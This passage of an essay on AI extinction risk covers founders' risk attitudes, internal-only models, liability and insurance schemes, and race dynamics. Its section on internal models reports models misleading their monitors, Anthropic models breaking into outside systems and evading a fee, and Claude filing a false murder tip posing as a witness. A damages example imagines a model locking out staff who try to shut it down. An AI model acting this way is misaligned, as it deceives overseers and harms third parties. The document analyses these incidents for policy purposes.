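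Some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Axios spoke to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened, which is some evidence that the fear is real.

#### Who stays and who leaves

People who think a project is too dangerous tend not to work on it. Suppose the true risk is 20% and ten equally capable people study it. Their honest estimates range from 5% to 50%, and each would go ahead only if they thought the risk was below 10%. Two of them, with estimates of 5% and 8%, start companies. The public sees two confident founders who have staked their lives on their judgement, and never hears from the eight who found other work. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

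Soares and Yudkowsky believe that something like this happened in AI. They write that those who truly understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them had convinced themselves that all would be well. They base this partly on conversations with many of the founders before the companies began. Anthropic fits this account poorly, because its founders left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety. Still, by June 2025 at least ten people, including several senior managers, had left leading AI companies because of serious worries about the technology, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language summary of Axios reporting. After each such departure, the remaining staff are, on average, more comfortable with the risk.

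The people who remain may also be bolder than others, even when they agree about the odds. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that the decision to deploy an AI able to do all economically valuable work will probably fall to a few political leaders or company heads with "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". Humanity would then behave as if it were much less cautious than the average person, or even as if it liked risk. The two economists infer this boldness from the leaders' public appearances and careers, which is weak evidence. But founding a company is risky, so founders are probably less cautious than most people.

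Growiec and Prettner also argue that even an average person's attitude to death is a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept. People may accept more risk to their own lives than they would want humanity to accept, because a person who dies can leave children behind. A mountaineer with a family knows that they will live on if he falls. Extinction would kill them too, so a developer who treats the danger from AI like the danger of mountaineering underestimates it, even from his own point of view.

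#### Reasons to believe what pays

In the online debate, the defender's opponent agreed that a vaccine that killed everyone within a week would never catch on. But if it killed people ten years later, and the king had a lucrative deal with the country that supplied it, he might well persuade himself that it was safe. AI resembles the slow vaccine because the money and admiration come immediately, while any catastrophe would come later. The opponent noted that politicians often adopt bad policies that also harm their own families, as many did during the Covid pandemic. The defender replied that few politicians die of their own policies, and doubted that so many AI researchers could all be fooling themselves.

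The number of people who work at AI companies is weak evidence of how dangerous they think the work is. An engineer who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone may also think that resigning would hardly change the odds, since the company would hire someone else. By staying, the engineer earns a salary that Soares and Yudkowsky put at six or seven figures, and faces almost the same risk as after resigning. A chief executive has less of an excuse, because his decisions affect the odds much more.

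Soares and Yudkowsky think such calculations explain only a small part of what is happening. They put more weight on ordinary human failings, and *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives several examples of inventors who harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian who had built a rocket car and a rocket plane by 1929, died the next year when an experimental engine exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the same lead he insisted was safe. Their example of Ronald Fisher is much weaker. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, smoked and cast doubt on the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. He died of colon cancer, which long-term smokers get 39% more often than non-smokers, so the chance that smoking caused his cancer is only about 28%.

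People can also get used to danger. Engineers generally design a bridge so that the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. A 10% chance of catastrophe is at least ten thousand times higher, yet AI researchers mention such figures casually. Anaesthetists also got used to a high risk. For more than two decades, between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 of their patients died, and they thought this a good record by the standards of medicine until simple monitoring rules in the 1980s cut the death rate about a hundredfold. The anaesthetists were not in danger themselves, but being in danger did not save Valier and Midgley.

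The last explanation is that some developers accept the danger in theory without feeling it. Soares and Yudkowsky discuss someone who said that AI will probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies", and who went on to start a leading AI company. They doubt that anyone really picturing the deaths of friends and children would talk like that. If they are right, the prospect of dying can't make such a person careful, because he doesn't expect it to happen to him.

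Soares and Yudkowsky admit that all of this is guesswork about other people's minds, and they are committed opponents of the companies. Critics could say something similar about them, since they have staked their reputations on the claim that AI will kill everyone. A founder who went ahead out of vanity might still be right that the risk was low. But his willingness to go ahead would not be good evidence of that, because he would probably have done the same if the risk had been high.

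### Risking one's own life and risking other people's

In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to show that it could inflame the stomach. He fell ill, recovered, and later shared a Nobel Prize for helping to discover what the bacterium does. Many people admire the experiment because he took the risk himself. If he had put the bacteria in the hospital's drinking water and drunk a glass himself, he would have shared the danger with everyone in the building, but he would have deserved prison. Valier's engine could likewise have killed bystanders, and his own death would not have excused that.

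The king could behave as Marshall did. He could take the vaccine a year before anyone else, let his subjects see what happened to him, and then let each of them accept or refuse it. If he instead vaccinates everybody on the same day, his subjects learn nothing from his injection until it is too late. An AI that can cause extinction is like the mass vaccination, because a developer who launches it cannot expose himself without exposing everyone else.

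Holod recounts that in June 2025 the founders of Axios, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, asked whether readers would board a plane if its odds of disaster were as high as AI's makers say AI's are, and whether they would build one and let others board. A pilot would die in almost any crash that killed the passengers, which probably makes pilots more careful. Regulators still license pilots, limit their working hours and keep unsafe aircraft on the ground. They would not let a pilot accept a 10% chance of crashing in return for a bonus at the destination, even if he sincerely thought the flight was worth the risk. Passengers have at least chosen to fly, but most of the people AI puts at risk have made no such choice and are more like people who live under the flight path.

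Sharing the danger does answer one moral complaint. A factory owner who lives upwind of his own smoke exploits his neighbours, because he keeps the profit and leaves them the harm. A developer who would die with the public isn't exploiting people in quite that way. Soldiers may likewise resent a general less if he leads from the front, but his right to command comes from the government that appointed him, and he would have it even if he stayed at headquarters.

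The claim that sharing a danger gives someone the right to decide also faces the difficulty that everyone shares this danger. If the founder may accept the risk because his life is at stake, the citizen may refuse it for the same reason, and about eight billion people are in her position, compared with only a few in his. For the founder's answer to take priority, his right to decide would have to come from something else, such as a vote, a law or his greater knowledge.

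### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Some people in the industry want developers to bear more of the danger themselves by keeping the strongest models inside the company. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, under one version of the plan outsiders would benefit from the models through particular applications in business, science and mathematics, without access to their full abilities.

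The companies already do some of this. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. It had no plans to release the model, and described such experimental versions as a standard part of its research (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Criminals cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. But restricting a model to internal use offers less protection if the model acts on its own. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The most advanced internal models have already shown signs of hiding their reasoning or misleading their monitors about it. Anthropic has warned that a model is not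 safe merely because it is internal, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

Internal work has already affected outsiders. Three Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and one of them was a research model that the company had not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes further cases in which its Claude models did things they should not have done on other organisations' websites. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites, and Anthropic informed each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the practical effects minimal and the cases much less serious than the break-ins.

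The best-known case is a false tip about a murder. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the tip form. Claude wrote as if it were a witness who remembered seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic believes Claude was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

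The tip did no known harm, because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the event, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. They also considered it serious that an AI had passed off something it made up as information from a person who knew about a homicide.

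The incident is better evidence about supervision than about what the strongest internal models would do, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model that had been on sale for months. The website's own spam filter stopped the tip, and the people who could have suffered from it, such as the victim's family or an innocent man who matched a description, did not know a test was under way. Anthropic did find the case and publish it, which a more secretive company might not have done. But it took ten weeks to notice a crude mistake by one of its weaker models, and it might take longer to notice a subtle mistake by a stronger one.

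Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That should prevent many similar accidents, but evaluations are only part of how the company uses its models. In one of the October cases, Claude obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee while a researcher was using it for ordinary work. A model that writes code, handles messages and looks up information for thousands of employees is hard to isolate without making it much less useful.

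Secrecy also carries risks. The online essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a wide gap between internal and public models would leave society less able to understand and react to new abilities, and would concentrate power among those with access. Outsiders would also lose tools that could help them do safety research and coordinate a response. The essay cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see the explosive growth in AI abilities. But releasing a dangerous model so that people can learn about it also makes it available to those who would misuse it. A company could partly avoid this dilemma by letting independent inspectors examine its internal models and publish what they find.

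Internal-only use could also widen the gap between the founder and the citizen. Suppose that without access to the best models, the citizen's benefit falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The highest risk she would accept then falls from about 2% to about 1%, while the founder might gain more than before because only the founder's company has the models. The applications in science and mathematics could restore her benefit, but the company would decide which to offer and at what price.

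Employees with firsthand knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These employees would die in the same catastrophe as the executives, yet they do not trust that sharing the danger will keep the executives careful.

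## Making developers pay through liability and insurance

Having to pay for harm could make executives more careful even when fear of death does not. On one common view, a company may run a dangerous activity as long as it pays for all the harm it causes. If it can compensate every victim in full and still make a profit, the activity does more good than harm and nobody ends up worse off. Otherwise, the company has a strong reason to stop. Regulators don't have to work out how dangerous the activity is, because the company knows the most about it and has its own money at stake.

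The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore wants liability to be the main way of governing advanced AI. He was answering three writers who thought lawsuits should mostly fill the gaps until regulators took over. But his proposal only works if companies pay the full cost of the harm they cause. At present they would often pay much less, either because victims couldn't win in court or because the harm would exceed what the company is worth.

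### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue whoever injured them. Under the usual rule, negligence, a company pays only if the victims prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose that a new model has a 5% chance of causing a $2 billion accident. Safety tests that cost $50 million would reduce the chance to 2%, and the developer would still make a profit of $30 million after paying for them. Under a negligence rule, the developer would run the tests, because a court would probably find it careless if it skipped them, and its expected damages would then be $100 million. After the tests it would launch the model with the remaining 2% risk, which has an expected cost of $40 million. The victims would bear that cost because the developer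 took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would bear it and lose $10 million on average, so it would cancel the launch or look for a safer design.

Negligence gives a developer a reason to launch carefully, while strict liability also gives it a reason to consider not launching. Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that current US law does not count refraining from building an AI system as a reasonable precaution. Victims therefore have to identify some other step that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody fully understands why the model did what it did.

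US courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts could treat training unpredictable AI systems the same way, but a company might argue that AI is now too common to qualify. Suits over defective products may not impose strict liability either. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, judges following influential guidance from 1998 would weigh the risks of a product's design against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

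The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would make the largest developers strictly liable if one of their models caused a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use a contract to make a smaller company pay the damages.

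### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. The table shows what a company worth $1 trillion would expect to pay for several possible disasters if courts always held it liable. It values each life at $10 million, the same round figure used in the earlier estimate of the founder's share of the cost.

| Possible disaster | Expected harm | Expected payment |
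|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $100 billion in harm | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% chance of $1 trillion in harm | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% chance of human extinction | $800 trillion | zero |

In the third row, the company is judgment-proof for nine-tenths of the harm, so a precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to the public but only $5 billion to the company. If the harm were extinction, the same precaution would save the company nothing in damages, and it would have only other reasons to take the precaution, such as its executives' wish to stay alive.

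Liability could even lead a company to choose the wrong kind of risk. Suppose it can choose between a design with the risk in the second row and one with the risk in the third. The expected harm is the same, but the company would pay ten times as much for the second-row design. It would save $90 billion by choosing the third-row design, which risks a rarer but larger disaster.

### Weil's plan to charge for disasters in advance

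At Harvard in February 2026, Weil proposed combining strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and a new kind of punitive damages (Harvard Law School, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026).

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Another reason for them is that a company would otherwise pay too little if it escaped most of the lawsuits it deserved. Weil applies this reasoning to disasters that nobody could sue over. When a model causes a small accident related to an uninsurable risk, the court would also charge the developer for part of that larger risk. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

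In his formula, the punitive damages in each case are

N · (CP / CT) · (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer can expect to pay for smaller accidents. EP measures how closely the type of accident that harmed the victim relates to the larger risk. EP is 1 if the precautions that would halve the expected harm from such accidents would also halve the larger risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the smaller accidents.

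Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million a life, N is $80 billion. The developer expects to pay $2 billion for smaller accidents. A hospital wins $10 million because the model locked out staff who were trying to switch it off. That is 0.5% of the $2 billion, so with an average EP the punitive damages are 0.5% of N, or $400 million. Resisting shutdown is a strong warning sign, so EP might be twice the average and the punitive damages $800 million. For a $10 million case about a wrong answer on a tax return, EP might be a tenth of the average, and the punitive damages would be $40 million.

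If the chance of extinction were 1%, N would be $800 trillion, roughly seven times what the world produces in a year. No company could pay even a small fraction of that. Because a developer can't lose more than it owns, it might ignore the threat of damages and go ahead. Compulsory insurance is meant to prevent this. Weil would let a company train or deploy a powerful model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. No insurer would sell one that covered damages on this scale, so at the risks company leaders mention, making developers pay the full cost would amount to a ban.

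Weil admits that current US law is poorly suited to his plan. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and have never based them on a disaster that didn't happen. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the hospital example would be at least forty times. Weil thinks judges have the power to make the changes he wants, but that a legislature is more likely to make them. Legislation would also warn developers in advance, while a court has to wait for a case.

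### Would the plan work?

The plan depends on small accidents happening before large ones. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that it wouldn't work very well if such warnings were rare, or if company leaders expected them to be. He also accepted that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large risk. His formula therefore gives a lot of weight to how closely the two are related.

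The warnings in 2026 have done little damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Weil's plan would work with much smaller cases, but it needs a victim with a loss, and the Hugging Face break-in and the false murder tip caused almost none. Since punitive damages in the formula are proportional to compensation, a near miss that reveals a great deal about the danger may cost the developer almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute's bill would be an even weaker basis for the plan, because its strict liability starts only at 100 deaths or a similar loss.

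Victims must still show which model harmed them, and how. Weil thinks this will often be easier than for climate change, since investigators can trace many AI accidents to one system. Deliberate misuse is harder to attribute. If a terrorist uses an AI model, two textbooks and a friend's advice to make a weapon, it isn't obvious how much of the harm the model caused. The Brighter Side's *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, to trace the human decisions behind an accident, including the goal the developer set, the training, the permissions and safeguards, the user's instructions, and the monitoring afterwards. That would help a court divide the blame, but victims would still need the company's records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) therefore calls for developers to document their work thoroughly, and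 argues that good records would also protect responsible developers in court.

The Future of Life Institute would let victims collect the whole sum from any developer that contributed to the model, and leave the developers to divide the bill among themselves. This helps when one of them is bankrupt. But Weil points out that adding more defendants raises the largest payable sum less than tenfold.

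*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages, only 0.2% of the $10 trillion disaster in the table. Insurers are also judgment-proof, so they have no financial reason to charge for a risk of extinction unless the law makes them pay for it earlier. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance without liability probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause. If courts never make a developer pay, its insurer has little reason to care how the developer behaves.

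In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many already have insurance against injury, and a broad rule would make them pay twice for much of the same coverage, which would leave them worse off if the extra cost exceeded the gain in safety. This is a good objection to strict liability for everyday accidents, but a weaker one for catastrophes, because few households have insurance against them.

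Estimating N is perhaps the hardest task, because a jury must put a figure on the chance of something that has never happened. Weil calls this a formidable challenge, but argues in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that it is not unique to liability. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model also has to judge how dangerous it is. But a regulator can decide that a model is too dangerous without settling on an exact figure. The formula requires one, and a tenfold mistake in N changes the damages tenfold.

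Critics also worry about lost benefits. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, who feared that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. The Future of Life Institute's bill would spare start-ups and universities, because it covers only the developers of the largest models. But liability could still stop worthwhile projects, because companies collect only a small part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the social value of their innovations. Suppose that a medical model would bring patients $100 billion in benefits, earn its developer $2 billion, and cause $5 billion in expected harm. Under strict liability the developer would abandon it, even though its benefits would far exceed its harms. A government could make the project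 viable by paying part of the damages or by rewarding the developer for the benefits to patients. Either would be fairer than leaving the people it injured without compensation so that others could benefit.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers injuries and property damage that the public suffers in a nuclear accident. Each operator must now buy $500 million of insurance for each reactor site. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this makes a little over $16 billion available in total, and operators owe nothing more. The Act directs Congress to consider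 further compensation but does not guarantee any, so victims and taxpayers bear the remaining loss.

The American system easily covered the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million. But it could not have covered one as costly as Fukushima in 2011. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the compensation alone at ¥7.9 trillion, or about $70 billion, more than four times the American limit. Although Japan puts no limit on an operator's liability, the operator could not pay that much, so the government had to finance the compensation and take control of the company.

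*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a version of the nuclear liability system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for certain critical accidents, and victims could sue only them, not the other companies involved. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would limit what they owed so that insurers would be willing to cover it at affordable premiums. The limit would be well above what a developer could pay by itself.

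Pooling liability among developers would guarantee victims more money than a bankrupt developer could give them. It would also give each developer a reason to watch the others, since it would have to help pay for their mistakes. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear reactors, and a disaster that ruined one developer would probably make the others' shares collapse as well. A limit on liability also caps the financial incentive to take precautions, because a developer would owe no more for a $10 trillion disaster than for one that just reached the limit.

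### Who would lose the money in 2026

Anthropic has an expected market value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion but has not yet made a steady profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to the updated filing it made on 2 November before its planned stock-market listing. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due within a year. Most of its expected market value depends on future profits, which a serious AI accident could destroy just as the victims began to sue.

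The founders were to keep 50.1% of shareholders' votes through a single special share. Other investors would therefore bear much of the financial loss from a bad decision but have little say in it. However, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the company's prospectus lists existential risks to humanity among the risks of buying its shares, so investors who read it can decide not to buy. Those who do buy can lose only the price of their shares, because the law does not make shareholders pay a company's debts.

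The victims would also have to compete with the company's other creditors. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets collect from those assets first, and accident victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. A developer's promises to spend on computing could therefore reduce what its victims recover. Suppose that after a disaster a developer has $300 billion left, owes victims $600 billion, and owes suppliers $300 billion for broken contracts. Victims and suppliers would each receive a third of what they were owed, leaving the victims $400 billion short.

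Losses could spread well beyond the AI companies. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the technology companies building AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The Bank warned that complex and opaque financing made trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that these companies' financial exposure has passed $4 trillion. The Bank was mainly worried about disappointing profits, but an AI accident could damage the same loans. Savers could then lose money through their banks or pension funds without having chosen to invest in AI. A government might also rescue a developer to prevent a financial crisis, and taxpayers would then pay for the harm the developer had done.

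### The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act

Some members of Congress want to make developers easier to sue. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in well, since nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack another company. But a model that helps a criminal is doing what its user intended, so the description fits deliberate misuse less well.

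The bill would also let the government block dangerous models, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that it would include civil penalties and let states pass stronger laws. As Hashim and his co-authors describe it, the liability clause has no minimum number of deaths, so it could apply to the small accidents Weil's plan needs. But a right to sue doesn't increase the amount a company can pay. Most of the bill's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, and the botnet Amodei fears could come sooner.

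*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a second proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Neither proposal is law, and legislators often give up liability first. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that California's failed 2024 bill would have made large developers liable for critical harms. Its successor, whose sponsor summed up the change as "No liability," instead required them to publish safety information.

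### Compensation and permission

Even a company that could pay for all the harm it caused would not automatically have the right to cause it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why people may not do whatever they like to others as long as they compensate them afterwards. Part of his answer is that people would live in fear. If anyone were allowed to break your arm and then pay for it, you would worry even if it never happened, and nobody would owe you anything for the worry.

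He also points out that compensation can be less than a fair price. Suppose a builder would gain $2 million by demolishing a house worth $400,000 to its owner. If he needs her permission, she can ask for $1 million and share in the gain. If he is allowed to demolish it first and compensate her later, she gets $400,000 and he keeps the rest. An AI company that only has to pay for the harm it does is in the same position as the builder who doesn't need permission. And unlike the owner of a house, someone who has died cannot be compensated.

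Nozick thinks people must accept some risks from others, because if they could forbid every risk, nobody could drive a car. He thinks a society may stop someone with epilepsy from driving but should compensate him, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. It owes nothing to a person it stops from playing Russian roulette on others. Few people need to build superintelligence to lead an ordinary life, so on this test a government could probably forbid it without compensating the developers.

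Weil's plan is meant to deter developers, but it would not compensate most of the people they endanger. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is an expected loss of $10 per person, but only the few people who were harmed in a smaller accident and sued would receive the punitive damages. A developer could instead send $10 to each of the eight billion people at risk. People who thought $10 was too little could return it, but they would still be in danger.

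## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A developer could admit that nobody has given it permission and that it could never pay for the worst disasters, but still argue that people would be in more danger if it stopped. It could say that its rivals would build the same technology almost as soon, and perhaps with less care.

AI companies have used this argument for years. Häggström quotes Altman as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because every year it gets cheaper to build and more groups are trying. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei writes: "If one company does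 not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He adds that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

Many groups are researching human-level AI, but few could replace a leading company today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up.

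"Someone else would do the same" is also a weaker defence than "someone else would do worse". If a rival would do the same, it makes no difference whether a developer stops or continues. But a careful developer can make the world safer by beating a more reckless rival. Anthropic relies mainly on the claim that others would do worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes its competitors compete on safety too.

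### When a careful newcomer lowers the risk

A company that joins the race for this reason is making the factual claim that the total risk is lower with it than without it. Suppose, for example, that the existing labs carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, whichever of them wins, and that a newcomer carries a 5% risk and would win half the time. If nothing else changes when it joins, the total risk falls to 7.5%, the average of 10% and 5%.

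But the newcomer also gives the other labs a reason to hurry. If the added competition raises every lab's risk by half, the existing labs carry a 15% risk and the newcomer 7.5%, so the total is 11.25%. The newcomer has made the world more dangerous, even though it is still the safest lab in the race. If competition instead raised every lab's risk by one third, the total would rise from 7.5% back to 10%, and the newcomer's entry would make no difference to the overall risk.

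More generally, let r be the newcomer's risk as a share of the existing labs' risk, w its chance of winning, and k the number by which the added competition multiplies everyone's risk. Joining lowers the total risk if

k · (1 − w · (1 − r)) < 1

If the newcomer is half as risky as the others but has only a 10% chance of winning, it does harm once it raises everyone's risk by more than about 5%. If it has a 50% chance of winning but is only a quarter less risky, the threshold is about 14%. A company therefore needs both a good chance of winning and a large safety advantage, and founders are likely to overestimate both.

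Amodei's idea of a race to the top implies that k can be less than one. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If such pressure cut every lab's risk by a tenth, the total in the example would fall to 6.75%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same, and that a company can set a good example from second place. A company far behind would attract fewer recruits and have less influence, which justifies staying close to the leaders but doesn't justify overtaking them.

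Nobody has measured k, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players in an experiment have much less to lose than real companies, but the result suggests that even a careful leader could make its rivals more reckless.

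Anthropic is now one of the leaders. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it is winning the race that Amodei complains about. According to AP, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work. Even so, it's hard to describe Anthropic as a small, careful addition to a race that would be just as fast without it.

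Leaving the race doesn't necessarily undo the harm of joining it. If the newcomer in the example quits after raising the total risk to 11.25%, and its rivals keep up their faster pace, the risk rises to 15%. In that case the company should stay, although it should never have joined. The argument is therefore dangerous, because a company can create the conditions that later justify its staying. But if its departure would let its rivals slow down, the risk could return to 10%.

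### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of such a race in 2016, in "Racing to the Precipice". "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (2021) builds on it. In the 2016 model, each team has a capability c, which represents how fast it could build the AI without precautions and is drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

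A disaster gives every team 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the most capable team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s · (1 − e). The runner-up therefore accepts defeat only if

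s · (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e. A leader that wants to win can be no safer than this. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(n · e) or 1, whichever is smaller. The table shows the average risk of disaster when enmity (e) is 1.

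| | Nobody's capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer, because differences in skill then matter more than cutting corners, and halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling μ. Surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger, because teams that know they are almost level have to cut safety drastically to stay ahead.

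Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the greater caution that the careful newcomer relies on. All its teams want to win equally badly and none is more cautious by temperament, so in the model an extra team can only do harm.

Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't make a promise or respond to a rival's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to maintain when they can't see each other's capabilities. Knowing a rival's capabilities can therefore be dangerous in a single contest, but it can help firms that have agreed to slow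 down check on each other.

### Does it matter that someone else would have done it?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research further. Someone who cares only about consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do.

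George could do some good by working slowly, but a careful AI company has to win the race or come close. It must therefore work about as fast as the people it is trying to keep out.

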